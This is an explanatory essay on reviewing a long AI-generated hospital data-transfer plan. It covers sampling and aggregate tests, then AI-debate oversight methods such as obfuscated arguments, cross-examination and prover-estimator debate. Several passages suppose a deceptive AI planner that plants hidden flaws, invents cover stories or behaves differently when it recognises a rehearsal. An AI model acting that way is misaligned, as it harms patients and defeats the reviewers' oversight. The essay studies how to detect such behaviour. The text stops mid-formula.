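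Engineers then calculate how much damage the hardware tolerates, starting from the smallest flaw that inspectors can reliably detect. The same calculation works for plans. If a reviewer had only quick checks, every step could be four hours short without the reviewer being able to recognise a flaw. The plan could then be 800 hours short in total, and a hospital that can't absorb that shortfall would need a better check.

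### Testing the sum as well as the steps

One better check is an aggregate test, which examines the sum or overall result of many steps instead of each step alone. Suppose now that the reviewer can't work out the hours exactly, but makes an independent estimate for each of 20 opened steps, with random errors that have a standard deviation of two hours. Assume that an honest plan would give the correct figures. Each step of the actual plan is one hour short, which is half a standard deviation of the reviewer's estimate.

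Testing step by step, the reviewer objects if any shortfall is too large to be chance. To keep the chance of a false alarm across all 20 steps at 5 percent, each test can have a false-alarm rate of only

1 − 0.95^(1/20) = 0.26 percent.

This puts the threshold at 2.80 standard deviations. A step that is half a standard deviation short crosses it only if the reviewer's random error adds another 2.30, which happens about 1.07 percent of the time. The chance that at least one of the 20 steps crosses the threshold is

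1 − (1 − 0.0107)^20 ≈ 19 percent.

Now suppose the reviewer adds up the 20 differences and tests the sum once. If the plan is honest, the sum is zero on average, and its standard deviation is √20 = 4.47 times that of one estimate. For a 5 percent false-alarm rate, the threshold is 1.645 × 4.47 = 7.36. The 20 shortfalls add up to 10 on average, which is 2.64 above the threshold, or 0.59 standard deviations of the sum. The test therefore detects the error about 72 percent of the time.

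Testing the sum works better because the shortfalls all add up while the reviewer's random errors partly cancel. It also benefits much more from additional inspections. The test on the sum detects the error 95 percent of the time when the reviewer opens 44 steps. Testing each step separately would detect it only about 25 percent of the time even if the reviewer opened all 200, because the threshold has to rise with the number of tests.

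The comparison changes when the same 200 missing hours come from fewer steps.

| How the plan loses 200 hours | Step-by-step tests | Test on the sum |
|---|---|---|
| 10 hours from each of 20 steps | 89% | 62% |
| 4 hours from each of 50 steps | 68% | 67% |
| 1 hour from each of 200 steps | 19% | 72% |

Franklin's *The Sampling Distribution of the D Statistic* explains why the last column varies. Safeguards inspectors project the differences found in a sample onto the whole group of items and call the result the D statistic. Franklin splits its variance into a part due to sampling and a part due to measurement, whatever caused the differences. When every step is one hour short, any 20 steps give the same total shortfall, and the sampling part disappears. When 20 steps contain the whole error, the total depends on how many of them the reviewer draws. Spreading an error perfectly evenly therefore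 makes the test on the sum more reliable, even though it defeats the step-by-step tests.

Safeguards researchers have studied combining the two tests. Krieger and Avenhaus (2019), in *Optimal Tests for Verification Sampling Plans*, compared testing item by item, testing only the overall difference, and doing both. Krieger, Bevill and colleagues (2023), in *The effectiveness of sampling plans*, added the overall test to the IAEA's usual item-by-item tests because it is better at detecting bias defects. They also examined whether inspectors could then take fewer samples and still reach the required detection probability.

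The hospital's reviewer can use both tests and lose little detection power. If each test has a false-alarm rate of 2.5 percent, the combined rate is at most 5 percent. The reviewer still detects the 20 empty steps about 89 percent of the time and the evenly spread error at least 61 percent of the time.

Statisticians have other tests for errors in a small, unknown fraction of items. *Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures* (2004) analyses one that in effect checks whether too many results are mildly suspicious, even if none is alarming alone. The reviewer doesn't need to know how many items are wrong or by how much. But *The Impossibility Region for Detecting Sparse Mixtures using the Higher Criticism* (2021) describes a mixture of many weak errors and a few moderately large ones that this test has no power to detect in very large samples, although a test that first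 aggregates the raw results can. A reviewer worried about flaws spread thinly should therefore record the size of each difference, not just whether each step passed.

### Many steps that are each almost certainly right

Doubt can also be spread thinly. Suppose each of the 200 steps is 99.5 percent likely to be right, independently of the others. Few reviewers would object to any of them. Yet the chance that all 200 are right is

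0.995^200 ≈ 37 percent.

If a plan has 200 steps and each independently has a 1 in 200 chance of being wrong, then on average one step is wrong, and the chance that every step is right is about 37 percent. Raising that chance to 95 percent would require an error rate of about 1 in 3,900 per step, which no reviewer can distinguish from 1 in 200 by reading a step. How much the 37 percent figure matters depends on the plan's stability, meaning whether it can still work despite a mistake.

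If each of a plan's 200 steps is 99.5 percent likely to be right, the chance that the whole plan is right can be anywhere from zero to 99.5 percent, depending on how the errors are related. It is 99.5 percent if one shared misunderstanding would make all the steps wrong together and nothing else can go wrong. It is zero if the planner always puts one flaw in a randomly chosen step, even though each step is still 99.5 percent likely to be right.

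A more realistic plan might depend on ten assumptions, such as which units the old system uses to store doses, with each assumption shared by 20 steps. If each assumption is 99.5 percent likely to be right and the steps can't fail in any other way, the whole plan is right about 95 percent of the time. The reviewer can then learn more by checking the ten assumptions than by opening 20 random steps. But a deliberately placed flaw may not follow from any assumption, so checking assumptions can't replace random inspection.

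Shared mistakes on the reviewer's side weaken the test on the sum. The IAEA's glossary distinguishes random error, which repeated measurements reduce, from systematic error, which they don't. Burr and colleagues (2016) show that systematic error limits the D statistic because a larger sample doesn't change its effect.

Suppose the reviewer's estimates are also all too high or too low by the same amount, which has a standard deviation of one hour. A reviewer who keeps the old threshold will raise a false alarm about 25 percent of the time. Correcting the threshold restores the 5 percent false alarm rate but lowers detection from 72 to about 23 percent. Opening all 200 steps would raise detection only to about 26 percent.

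The reviewer also has to know how large their own errors usually are. In simulations by Burr and colleagues, four past measurements were too few to estimate the uncertainty in the D statistic well, and 50 gave a much better estimate. A reviewer who has estimated only a handful of database steps has only a rough idea of how large half a standard deviation is.

### When the aggregate test fails

An aggregate test needs a quantity to add up. Staff hours and costs are easy to total, and a reviewer can sometimes construct a quantity when the plan gives none. If many steps each let one more person read some patient files, the reviewer can count how many people would have access at the end and compare that with how many need it. But if the training notes for nurses are slightly vague at every step, the reviewer has no obvious unit for adding up the vagueness.

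The errors also have to point in the same direction. When the harm lies in the total, as with a weekend that runs out of staff hours, harmful errors meet this condition automatically, because errors in opposite directions would cancel and leave the total about right. But if a plan makes some patients' doses slightly too high and others slightly too low, the sum looks correct even though each of those patients has the wrong dose.

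The reviewer can square the differences before adding them so that opposite errors don't cancel, but this is a much weaker test. For errors of half a standard deviation in random directions, it detects the problem about 19 percent of the time with 20 opened steps. Opening all 200 steps raises the detection rate to 74 percent, roughly what the ordinary sum achieves with 20 steps when the errors share a direction.

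The third requirement is an estimate that doesn't come from the planner. The IAEA's glossary describes an overall estimate in which inspectors use the operator's figure for any group of items they haven't measured. Such a group adds nothing to the difference, however wrong its figure is. A reviewer who starts from the plan's nine hours and asks whether they seem reasonable has a similar problem, so reviewers should probably write down their own estimates before seeing the plan's. A second AI model can supply estimates with little effort, but if it learned from the same data as the planner, it may underestimate the same steps, and the differences will then sum to nearly zero.

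### Checking the predicted outcome

When reviewers can't test the steps in aggregate, they can still work out what the plan should achieve and check whether it does. Nuclear accountants do this by calculating a material balance, which Burr and colleagues define as the beginning inventory plus transfers in, minus transfers out and the ending inventory. If nothing is missing, the result should be zero, apart from measurement error.

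The hospital could rehearse the transfer on a copy of its records and draw up a similar balance. The number of records in the old system should equal the number in the new one plus those that the plan deliberately leaves out. Computers count records exactly, so even one lost record would show up. Comparing the total dose of each drug before and after the transfer would reveal a dose in the wrong unit, which counting records would miss. The reviewer could notice a difference without knowing which of the 200 steps caused it or how many steps the error was spread over.

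The check works only for outcomes that the reviewer thought to measure. The temporary account with no end date changes neither the number of records nor any dose, so the rehearsal would pass with the account still open. A rehearsal also differs from the real weekend, when nurses keep entering new doses during the transfer. A hostile planner may recognise that it is in a rehearsal.

Some outcomes are too large or too slow to rehearse, so the reviewer has only a forecast. If the planner made that forecast by adding up its own understated steps, it will match the plan exactly. Large construction projects show how far off such forecasts can be. In *Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects*, Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl (2002) studied 258 transport projects worth $90 billion and found that the cost estimates used to decide whether to build were systematically too low. They concluded that error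 could not explain this and that the best explanation was lying.

The errors run in the same direction, which is good evidence against random mistakes but weaker evidence of lying. The underestimates could also be selected flaws, if approval favours projects whose estimates happen to be too low. Either way, decision-makers had reason to distrust the promoters' figures, as Flyvbjerg and colleagues advised.

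The hospital could use the same comparison if its agent had a record of finished plans. If 30 earlier transfers took on average 10 percent more staff time than the agent predicted, the reviewer could add 10 percent to the new forecast without inspecting any steps. The agent would have no such record for its first large transfer, so the reviewer would learn the true number of hours only during the weekend.

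## Arguments whose flaw no one can locate

A hospital that can't rehearse its transfer and has no record of earlier ones depends on the planner's argument that the plan will work. The reviewer may not be able to follow most of that argument, but a second AI system might follow it and identify the step to inspect. This is the hope behind AI debate, in which two AI systems argue about an answer, as Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in *AI safety via debate* (2018). In the versions that matter here, one system divides its answer into smaller claims, the other picks a claim it considers false, and the next round is only about that claim. After enough rounds, the disputed claim is small enough for a human judge to check, and the system that is right about it wins.

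Suppose Alice, one of the two systems, states how many prime numbers there are below a billion. The judge can't count them. Alice must also state how many are in the lower half of the range, and if her total is wrong, her figure for one of the halves must be wrong too. Bob, her opponent, names that half, and Alice divides it again. After about 30 rounds they disagree about a single number, and the judge checks whether it is prime. The judge can therefore catch a false total with some addition and subtraction and one simple test.

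Irving and colleagues based their proposal on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that is true, a good critic is far more useful than a sampling rule. The hospital's reviewer has a 10 percent chance of finding a single flaw with 20 random inspections, but would find it with one inspection if a critic pointed it out, which the critic can do only if it knows where the flaw is.

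### Debates between people about physics

Language models in 2018 were too weak to debate in ordinary language, so researchers at OpenAI had people play all the parts. *Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes debates from late 2019 in which two people who understood a physics problem argued before a judge who did not. One defended the right answer honestly and the other defended a wrong one. In a typical problem, the judge had to decide whether the water level falls, rises or stays the same when a floating ice cube containing a large air bubble melts. It stays the same, since the ice displaces its own weight of water and the air weighs almost nothing. The team wanted judges to choose the right answer more than 90 percent of the time after at most ten minutes of reading.

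When debates were free-form, dishonest debaters dodged questions and steered attention away from the weak parts of their arguments. The debates were unreliable even with clever, motivated judges who spent about an hour on them. The team then limited each round to one disputed claim and added a form of cross-examination to catch debaters who changed the meaning of their words. These rules helped, but dishonest debaters could still make arguments whose flaw no one could locate.

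Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* (2020) that a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. Both debaters knew that the conclusion was wrong, but neither knew which step was wrong, so the honest debater could only say that each step had a small chance of being false. An obfuscated argument is a long argument like this, known to contain a flaw that neither its author nor its critic can locate. The author can't locate the flaw because the argument relies on claims the author never established.

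The evidence consists mainly of argument trees for problems about icebergs, a train on a circular track and a ball on a string. Each node is a claim that the nodes below it are supposed to establish. Barnes and Christiano saw no easy way to find the flaw in the dishonest trees except to check every node. At the early branches, they could not tell which half of the tree contained the mistake.

Barnes and Christiano also published parts of two honest trees for comparison. One had about 30 nodes with less than half of it written out, and the other had more than 20 with only one branch followed to its end. In the first, the debaters gave probabilities for the claims at the ends of the branches, and their largest disagreement was between about 100 percent and 96 percent. Such a disagreement is hard for a judge to settle. Suppose the honest debater gives a true claim 99.9 percent, the other gives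 it 96 percent, and the rules score each debater by the logarithm of the probability they gave to the correct answer. The judge then has to be almost 99 percent sure of the claim to favour the honest debater. Barnes and Christiano wrote that in many cases the judge would need to be at least 99 percent confident, which they thought was probably too much to ask.

A difference of four points matters because small doubts add up over 30 claims, as they did over the hospital's 200 nearly certain steps. A debater can therefore concede that each step is probably right and still deny the conclusion.

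Barnes and Christiano did not report how many debates the dishonest side won with such arguments, or how often a fresh expert failed to find the flaw. When a reader asked whether they had shown the arguments to other experts, the reply was "Not systematically". In 2021 Barnes told Daniel Filan, host of an AI safety research podcast, that the team had written a number of these arguments and "eyeballed them", and that other people should not necessarily consider the finding established. Later papers have been less careful. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, write that obfuscation "emerged naturally in prior empirical work" and is probably where training would lead in some settings. The human debates are good evidence that the problem can occur outside mathematics, but they don't show how common it would be.

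### RSA-2048

Someone can be certain that an error exists and still be unable to find it, and such cases are easy to construct in arithmetic. RSA-2048 is a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes. Finding those primes is far beyond any known practical method, but a computer can quickly show that they exist.

The simplest such test uses the fact that if n is a prime greater than 2, the product of n − 1 twos leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by n. For n = 15, the product of 14 twos is 16,384, which leaves a remainder of 4. This shows that 15 is not prime without finding its factors, 3 and 5. More reliable tests, such as the Miller-Rabin test, also detect composite numbers without factoring them.

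Suppose a dishonest debater claims that RSA-2048 is prime. It is the product of two different primes, so exactly one of them is smaller than the number's square root. The debater divides the range up to the square root into 200 intervals and claims that each contains no factor. Of these claims, 199 are true. Both debaters know that one is false, because both can run a primality test.

Neither can say which interval is the false one. Anyone who could reliably name it could divide it into 200 smaller intervals, name the false one among those, and repeat. After about 134 rounds, the interval would contain only one number, the factor. Naming the false interval each time is therefore as hard as factoring RSA-2048.

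Barnes and Christiano use two intervals, above and below a number chosen so that both debaters consider each claim about equally likely to be true. With 200 intervals, the boundaries must also be chosen to make the claims about equally likely. The smaller prime probably has nearly as many digits as the square root, so if the intervals were of equal length, the honest debater could rule out many of them.

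The structure is almost the same as in the debate about counting primes, where Bob named the false half every time. He could do so because Irving and colleagues assumed debaters with unlimited computing power, which would also let the honest debater factor RSA-2048 and win.

### What the judge sees

The honest debater also has an argument based on the number failing the primality test and a proof that the test is reliable. The dishonest debater can answer that the proof contains a mistake that is too hard to find. Each debater then has a long argument that the other objects to without naming a step.

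Every step of the honest argument is correct, and so are almost all steps of the dishonest one. Suppose a dishonest argument has 1,000 steps, one of which is false, and the judge initially thinks an argument is as likely to be dishonest as honest. Finding that one randomly chosen step is correct should lower the judge's probability of dishonesty from 50 percent to 49.97 percent.

Neither of the obvious general rules for the judge works. The team's earlier rules treated an argument as correct if the opponent could not show a flaw in it, so an obfuscated argument wins. If the judge rejects every argument that the opponent claims is flawed, a dishonest opponent can block any long argument, however sound. The hospital would either approve bad plans or never approve a complicated one. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) describes obfuscated arguments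 as a way for a dishonest debater to force a draw. Barnes told Filan that draws worried her team as much as losses, because a method whose debates always end in a draw is useless.

### Why choosing where to look stops helping

In the hospital's plan, the planner that created a temporary account with no end date knew which step contained the flaw, and its answers could reveal that knowledge. A reviewer might ask what happens to the account after the move, get an evasive answer and inspect that step.

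Repeated questions to the planner will not reveal the flaw in an obfuscated argument, because the planner doesn't know where it is. Suppose the planner argues that no combination of its conversion rules can corrupt a patient's record, and divides this argument into 200 claims about groups of combinations. From experience with other transfers, the planner and the critic are both convinced that exactly one claim is false, but neither knows which. The planner can truthfully say that any single claim is 99.5 percent likely to be right. The reviewer can still ask whether the planner believes the whole argument, and an honest answer would be enough to reject the plan.

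The position of this flaw is accidental, even if the planner is deceptive in offering an argument it knows is wrong. Training could also select for such arguments if it rewards any argument that critics fail to refute.

Knowing where mistakes usually occur doesn't help reviewers find the flaw in these arguments. If each of the 200 claims is equally likely to be the false one, an expert who inspects 20 has a 10 percent chance of finding it, the same as someone who picks 20 at random. The chance is also the same when a planner hides its flaw at random. According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a debater who faces such an argument "can do no better than random guessing". In the interview with Filan, Barnes explained that a human judge who chose where to look would be guessing every time, and that debate was supposed to replace the guess with the debaters' knowledge.

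The size of the loss depends on how unevenly the critic's doubts are spread. If the critic had reason to think that 20 of the claims were each twice as likely as average to be false, opening those 20 would find the error 20 percent of the time. An expert who finds one branch of an iceberg argument slightly suspicious might have about that much of an advantage. The human debates did not measure how evenly experts' doubts are spread.

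For RSA-2048, the chance of finding the flaw at random is far below 10 percent. A reviewer who opens the false interval can't recognise it as false, because it contains far too many numbers to try. The reviewer can check only a claim about a single number, and there are more than 10^300 of those. The chance of finding a flaw at random therefore depends on how many steps there are once the plan is broken down far enough for the reviewer to recognise an error. That number may be much larger than the number of steps in the plan's outline.

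### Small arguments and robust arguments

Barnes and Christiano concluded that a judge can trust a large argument only if inspecting steps at random would have found its flaws. They said this could be true if the argument is small enough that a random search would find a single flaw, or robust enough that it fails only if many of its steps are wrong.

A reviewer with 20 inspections can find a single flaw 95 percent of the time only if the argument has at most 21 steps. It helps more if the argument can tolerate errors. If the hospital's plan would still work with any 26 steps wrong, the reviewer can trust it with 95 percent confidence after finding no flaws in a random sample of 20 steps. For very long arguments, the number of inspections needed depends only on the proportion of wrong steps the argument can tolerate. Twenty inspections that find no flaws are enough if it tolerates errors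 in 14 percent of its steps, and 299 are enough if it tolerates errors in 1 percent, whether it has a hundred thousand steps or a billion.

A claim that the new records system is faster than the old one could be this robust if it rests on thousands of separate timings, but a whole plan tree rarely is. If the division of the hospital's plan into eight stages leaves out a stage, the plan fails however good the other steps are. The top of the tree has only nine items, the summary and the eight stages, so the reviewer can open all of them and sample the steps below. This works if the lower steps are robust, but the hospital cannot tolerate an error in a step like "transfer medication lists".

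The condition is too strict as a general rule about trust. The primality test shows that the 200 claims about RSA-2048 can't all be true without locating the false one, and the hospital's rehearsal, where one is possible, can reveal a lost record even if no one finds the faulty step. Barnes and Christiano also left open the possibility that debaters can reliably find flaws in a restricted class of arguments. Their condition makes more sense as a limit on what a failed search proves. If a critic would find an existing flaw 90 percent of the time and reports none, a reviewer who initially thought a flaw was 50 percent likely should lower that to 9 percent. If the critic would find it only 10 percent of the time, a failed search is weak evidence that there is no flaw, as is finding no errors in a sample of 20 of the hospital's steps.

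Barnes and Christiano also state the limit in terms of complexity theory, which sorts problems by the computing resources they require. A computer can solve problems in the class P in a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Irving and colleagues had shown that debaters with unlimited computing power can lead a judge limited to P to the right answer for any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a moderate amount of memory, however long that takes. Barnes and Christiano claim that if the debaters are also limited to P, the judge can trust only conclusions in MA. These have a written proof short enough for the judge to check, where the judge may make random choices and accept a small chance of error.

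Debate between such debaters can establish only what they could also have established by writing out the whole argument for someone to check. A reader of *Debate update* suggested having both sides write out their arguments in this way, with each free to quote from the other's text. The reply was that this works only for arguments short enough to write down. If there is enough computing power to check that many steps, Barnes and Christiano would rather skip the debate and run a model trained to imitate a human checker over both texts.

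They offered the claim as an analogy, as Irving and colleagues had with their own result, and did not prove it for human debates. It is less discouraging for the hospital than it sounds, since a machine can read 200 steps and the commands beneath them. The difficulty arises when the reasons for believing in the steps are far longer than the steps. Barnes and Christiano believe many important decisions are like this, because experts are often justified in being 90 percent sure of something they could never prove to a layperson line by line. Barnes and Christiano did not test how many decisions this covers, but their view seems plausible, since an engineer may have good reason to think a schedule is too tight without being able to prove it.

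### Whether honest arguments look different

One objection is that judges could learn to recognise obfuscated arguments by other signs, and in the RSA-2048 case they probably could. The proof that the primality test works is fairly short, and a competent opponent would find any mistake in it. The opponent's failure to find one is therefore good evidence that the proof is sound, whereas failing to find a factor of RSA-2048 is no evidence that it has none. Barnes and Christiano accept this and don't think this example would defeat a real debate.

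They doubt that the same approach works for their physics problems. One possible sign of dishonesty is that an argument differs from how its author reached the answer. But an honest expert often reaches an answer through intuition and shortcuts, and must construct a different argument for a judge who doesn't share them. Length and complexity are also poor signs, because the honest trees were long too, and an error in any one of many nodes could have undermined them. Expert readers don't always notice errors either, since mathematicians have sometimes believed incorrect proofs for years.

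Another reader proposed that the honest debater should start a debate about whether the opponent's argument is obfuscated. The reply called this "the obvious next step", but warned that an expert's suspicion may come from having solved many similar problems and be hard to justify to a judge one claim at a time. Barnes told Filan that in a debate about mechanics, she might be suspicious of an argument that avoided energy, since energy arguments are usually simpler. But she would have no idea what a reasonable argument about quantum physics looked like, and most judges would be in that position for most subjects.

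These replies show that no single sign is reliable, but judges might still learn something from several weak signs together. Researchers could test this by giving judges honest and obfuscated arguments of the same length on the same problems and counting how often the judges tell the two apart. They could also measure how often critics find the flaw, using problems like RSA-2048 but with primes the researchers chose themselves, so that they know which claim is false.

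Without such measurements, developers have to assume that the problem is absent or design around it. Buhl and colleagues outline how a developer could argue that an AI system trained by debate is safe, and one of their key assumptions is that obfuscated arguments are absent. To support this assumption, they rely on prover-estimator debate, the newer procedure that Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed so that a critic can win without locating the flaw.

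## Review procedures with proven guarantees

The rules that Barnes and colleagues published for human debaters at OpenAI include a defence against evasive opponents. A debater may cross-examine an earlier version of the opponent, restored to the moment just after it wrote the disputed claim. This should work better on an AI planner than on a person, because developers can save and copy a program. The copy answers in at most 200 characters and has no access to the later debate, so it can't tailor its answer to the branch the debaters went on to open. The questioner can put the same question to about ten copies, which can't communicate with each other, and show the judge whichever answer it likes.

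### What cross-examination exposes

Suppose the hospital's reviewer opens the step that creates the temporary account and asks the planner when the account will close. The planner can detect the reviewer's suspicion, so it might invent a later step that closes the account. Ten copies saved when the planner finished the plan would receive only the question. If the copies have to invent an answer, and each chooses at random between two plausible ones, all ten will agree only once in 512 times. The reviewer can notice a contradiction between their answers without knowing anything about databases.

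The planner can avoid contradictions by working out its whole story in advance. But then every copy will name the same step, say step 140, and the reviewer can open it and see that it doesn't close the account. Barnes and colleagues write that a dishonest debater must either commit to all the details, which lets the honest debater focus on the flaw, or answer inconsistently.

Cross-examination therefore works well against deliberately placed flaws that need a cover story, but less well against others. The planner could consistently answer that the account stays open in case support staff need it. That sounds reasonable, so the reviewer still has to recognise the danger. The reviewer also has to ask about the right thing, although a question like "Who can read patient files a month after the move?" covers the whole plan.

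In theory, cross-examination greatly strengthens debate. Barnes and colleagues report a proof that it extends debate from PSPACE to NEXP, the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check in exponential time. The written-out argument can then be far too long for anyone to read, provided the copies answer consistently about every part of it.

None of this helps with an obfuscated argument. The copies can't locate the flaw either, so they aren't concealing it with a false account that the reviewer could expose.

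### Doubly-efficient debate

One remedy is to make the author write out the whole argument in steps, each small enough for a person to check. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) proves that an honest critic can then win with a reasonable amount of computation. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* describes the simplest version. One AI system writes out every step and, wherever a step depends on human judgement, predicts what a person would say. A second system points to one step it considers wrong. A person checks that step, and the result decides the debate.

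In the debate procedure from *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, the honest AI system needs only slightly more computing than it would take to solve the problem, and the number of human judgements stays the same however long the argument is. The honest system can win even if its opponent uses exponentially more computing steps.

*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* gives the example of a researcher who asks a model to combine all the studies on whether caffeine helps students learn. The model must judge whether each study has clear methodological flaws. Checking every judgement would take the researcher a long time, but an opponent can point to the worst one. People may disagree about a study, so in the full version the model predicts the probability that a person would give a certain answer. The opponent can challenge that probability, and a sample of human answers settles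 the dispute.

If the hospital's planner wrote out its argument in this way, a good critic could point the reviewer to a single flaw, whether accidental, selected or placed. But the critic has to be willing and able. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) object in *How to Avoid Debate* that debate needs two equally able systems, one of them truthful, and that this may be unrealistic. A critic that also doesn't know about the doses in micrograms would read every step and find nothing wrong.

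The other drawback is the length of the argument. If the planner's case rests on 200 claims, and each takes 10,000 small steps to justify to a person, the full argument has two million steps. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* acknowledges that for some problems the argument could be as long as all the text that a language model learned from, which would make the guarantee useless in practice.

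In an obfuscated argument, the critic doesn't know which of the 200 claims to challenge. The two million steps therefore can't be reduced to 200 + 10,000 = 10,200 by writing out only the claim that the critic challenges.

*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* suggests a way for the critic to show that the author is bluffing. If the author claims to know that a huge number has no factor in some interval, the critic can multiply two primes of its own and ask a fresh copy of the author whether the product has a factor in a given interval. The critic knows the factors, so it can expose a false answer.

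This works only if the critic can invent problems that have known answers and look like the real ones. For some problems it can't. For example, a proof-of-work puzzle asks for an input that makes a cryptographic function produce a prescribed kind of output, and it is hard to find even one such puzzle together with its solution. A reader asked what would happen if the copy answered "I don't know". According to the reply, this would count against the author only if the two problems were equally hard, and nobody knew how to make that condition precise.

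### Prover-estimator debate

In Brown-Cohen and colleagues' prover-estimator debate, the critic only has to say how likely each claim is to be true, rather than name the false one. One AI system, the prover, defends a yes-or-no answer, and the other, the estimator, acts as the critic. In the July 2026 revision, the estimator first gives a probability for the main claim, and each round then goes as follows.

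1. The prover says whether the estimator's probability for the current claim is too high, too low or about right.
2. The prover splits the claim into q subclaims. (Here q is a number of subclaims and has nothing to do with the chance of recognising a flaw.)
3. The estimator gives a probability for every combination of true and false subclaims, which also determines a probability for each subclaim on its own.
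4. A trusted random device draws one combination from those probabilities. The result counts as 1 if that combination makes the current claim true and as 0 if it doesn't. If the prover said "too low", its reward is this number minus the estimator's earlier probability. If it said "too high", the sign is reversed, and if it said "about right", the reward is zero. The estimator loses whatever the prover gains.
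5. The prover picks one subclaim to open, and the estimator's probability for that subclaim carries over to the next round.

After d levels of splitting, a person judges the last subclaim, and this judgement replaces the random draw. The procedure takes the evidence from a copy of the prover that has seen none of the debate, to prevent the prover from adapting its evidence to the branch it opened. The prover also receives a small reward at the start if a random draw from the estimator's first probability matches its answer. The possible reward grows by a fixed factor each round, so the human judgement counts most.

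The prover can pick the part to open, even though it may have put the flaw there, because it gains nothing by picking a safe part. It has to find a place where the estimator is wrong and say in which direction.

Consider again the 200 claims about conversion rules, exactly one of which is false, and suppose that a person can settle any one of them but not all. The plan needs every claim to be true. The estimator gives the whole argument a probability of 0 and each claim 99.5 percent. These figures are consistent, because they describe a situation in which exactly one claim is false and each is equally likely to be the one. The rewards before the last round are therefore all zero. If the prover now picks a claim and calls 99.5 percent too low, it gains 0.005 if the claim is true and loses 0.995 if it is false. On average it earns

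199/200 × 0.005 − 1/200 × 0.995 = 0.

The prover also earns zero on average by calling the probability too high. Without knowing where the flaw is, the estimator has prevented the prover from profiting from a false argument. The result is different if the prover knows more than the estimator.

| The 200 claims | The prover's best move | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| All true, and the prover knows it | Pick any claim and call 99.5% too low | 0.005 |
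| One false, and nobody knows which | No move is better than another | 0 |
| One false, and only the prover knows which | Pick the false claim and call 99.5% too high | 0.995 |

The third case is a planted flaw. The prover earns the most by planting one and then pointing to it. This would help a reviewer of one plan but would be harmful in training, because it rewards the planner for planting flaws. The proof avoids the problem by letting the estimator run the prover as part of its own calculation. If the prover would bet against claim 17, for example, the estimator can see this and lower the claim's probability in advance. In practice, the estimator must therefore know at least as much as the planner about where the flaws are, which is probably hard to arrange if the planner is the more capable system.

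The example also shows why the hospital learns very little from one debate. In 199 out of 200 debates about the flawed argument, the prover earns 0.005, the same as for a sound one, and the person who judges the last claim sees a true claim. The procedure makes false arguments unprofitable on average, which is useful to a developer who trains a planner on thousands of plans. It doesn't find the flaw, so it isn't useful to a hospital with one plan.

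### Stability and plans that need every step

In the first case in the table, the estimator was completely wrong about the whole argument but only half a percentage point off on each claim. If small errors in the parts can add up to a large error in the conclusion, a dishonest estimator can reject a sound argument at little cost. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require stability, which bounds this effect with a number ρ. (It is unrelated to the ρ in hidden random review.)

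A split is ρ-stable if, for every ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρ × ε whenever each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε. This must hold however the errors are related. A small ρ means the conclusion doesn't depend much on any one subclaim.

The paper's example is a claim that most studies of a drug support it. Suppose 400 of 600 studies are favourable. To overturn the majority, at least 100 favourable studies have to be wrong. The most efficient way to do this is to choose 100 of the 400 at random to be wrong. Each favourable study is then wrong with probability 1/4, and the conclusion is certainly wrong. Since 1 = 4 × 1/4, the claim has ρ = 4.

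A plan that needs all of its q steps to succeed is much less stable. If each step is wrong with probability at most ε, the chance that at least one is wrong is at most the sum of these bounds, q × ε, so ρ is at most q. It is also at least q, because if exactly one step is wrong, and each is equally likely to be that step, then each step is wrong with probability 1/q but the plan fails with certainty. So ρ = q, which is 200 for the hospital's 200 steps.

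Splitting such a plan more gradually doesn't help. If the prover repeatedly halves it, each split has ρ = 2, but reaching single steps takes eight levels, and these values multiply to 2^8 = 256. Extra safeguards within a step make that step more likely to work, but the plan still needs all 200 steps, so ρ stays at 200 at that level. Making the plan as a whole tolerate mistakes does help. If it still worked with any 26 steps wrong, at least 27 would have to be wrong for the plan to fail, and ρ would be 200/27, or about 7.4.

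If the prover can only offer an unstable argument, the procedure rejects it, even if it is true. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe this as erring on the side of safety, because the procedure can't distinguish true unstable arguments from false ones. The honest arguments about icebergs were probably unstable too. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that a future procedure might treat exact and uncertain claims separately, with a computer checking formal proofs of the mathematical claims. This might work for the conversion rules in the hospital's plan, but not for whether nurses will manage on Monday.

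The definition of stability has needed correction. *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) announced the procedure in June 2025, but the main theorem in the first preprint contained an error. According to the July 2026 revision, the original definition used conditional probabilities (the probability of one subclaim given the answers to others). The corrected definition uses marginal probabilities (the probability of each subclaim on its own).

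A claim's chance of being false on its own can be very different from its chance of being false once the other claims are known to be true. In the estimator's figures, each of the 200 claims has a 0.5 percent chance of being false, but if the other 199 turn out to be true, the last one is certainly false. Chen, Li and Xun found and fixed the error and are now co-authors on the paper.

### What the theorems promise

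Completeness, one of the first theorem's two halves, protects an honest prover. It assumes that the prover can correctly answer every subclaim it might have to defend and that its splits are ρ-stable. If each assumption fails on at most a share γ of questions, then on all but a share 2γ the prover earns at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on average, regardless of the estimator's behavior or computing power.

The other half, soundness, limits what a dishonest prover can earn. For every prover there is an estimator that keeps the prover's average reward to at most

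(share of questions answered correctly) / ρ^(d+1) + η,

where η is a margin that shrinks as the estimator uses more computing. This half doesn't require stability, and it holds even if nobody can settle the subclaims. A prover that answers a tenth of the questions wrongly therefore gives up about a tenth of the honest reward. For the hospital's plan, split once into 200 steps, the honest reward is only 1/200², or 1 in 40,000. If the plan tolerated 26 errors, it would be about 1 in 55.

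The estimator in the proof needs a number of operations on the order of

q × 2^(3q) × n × d² / η²,

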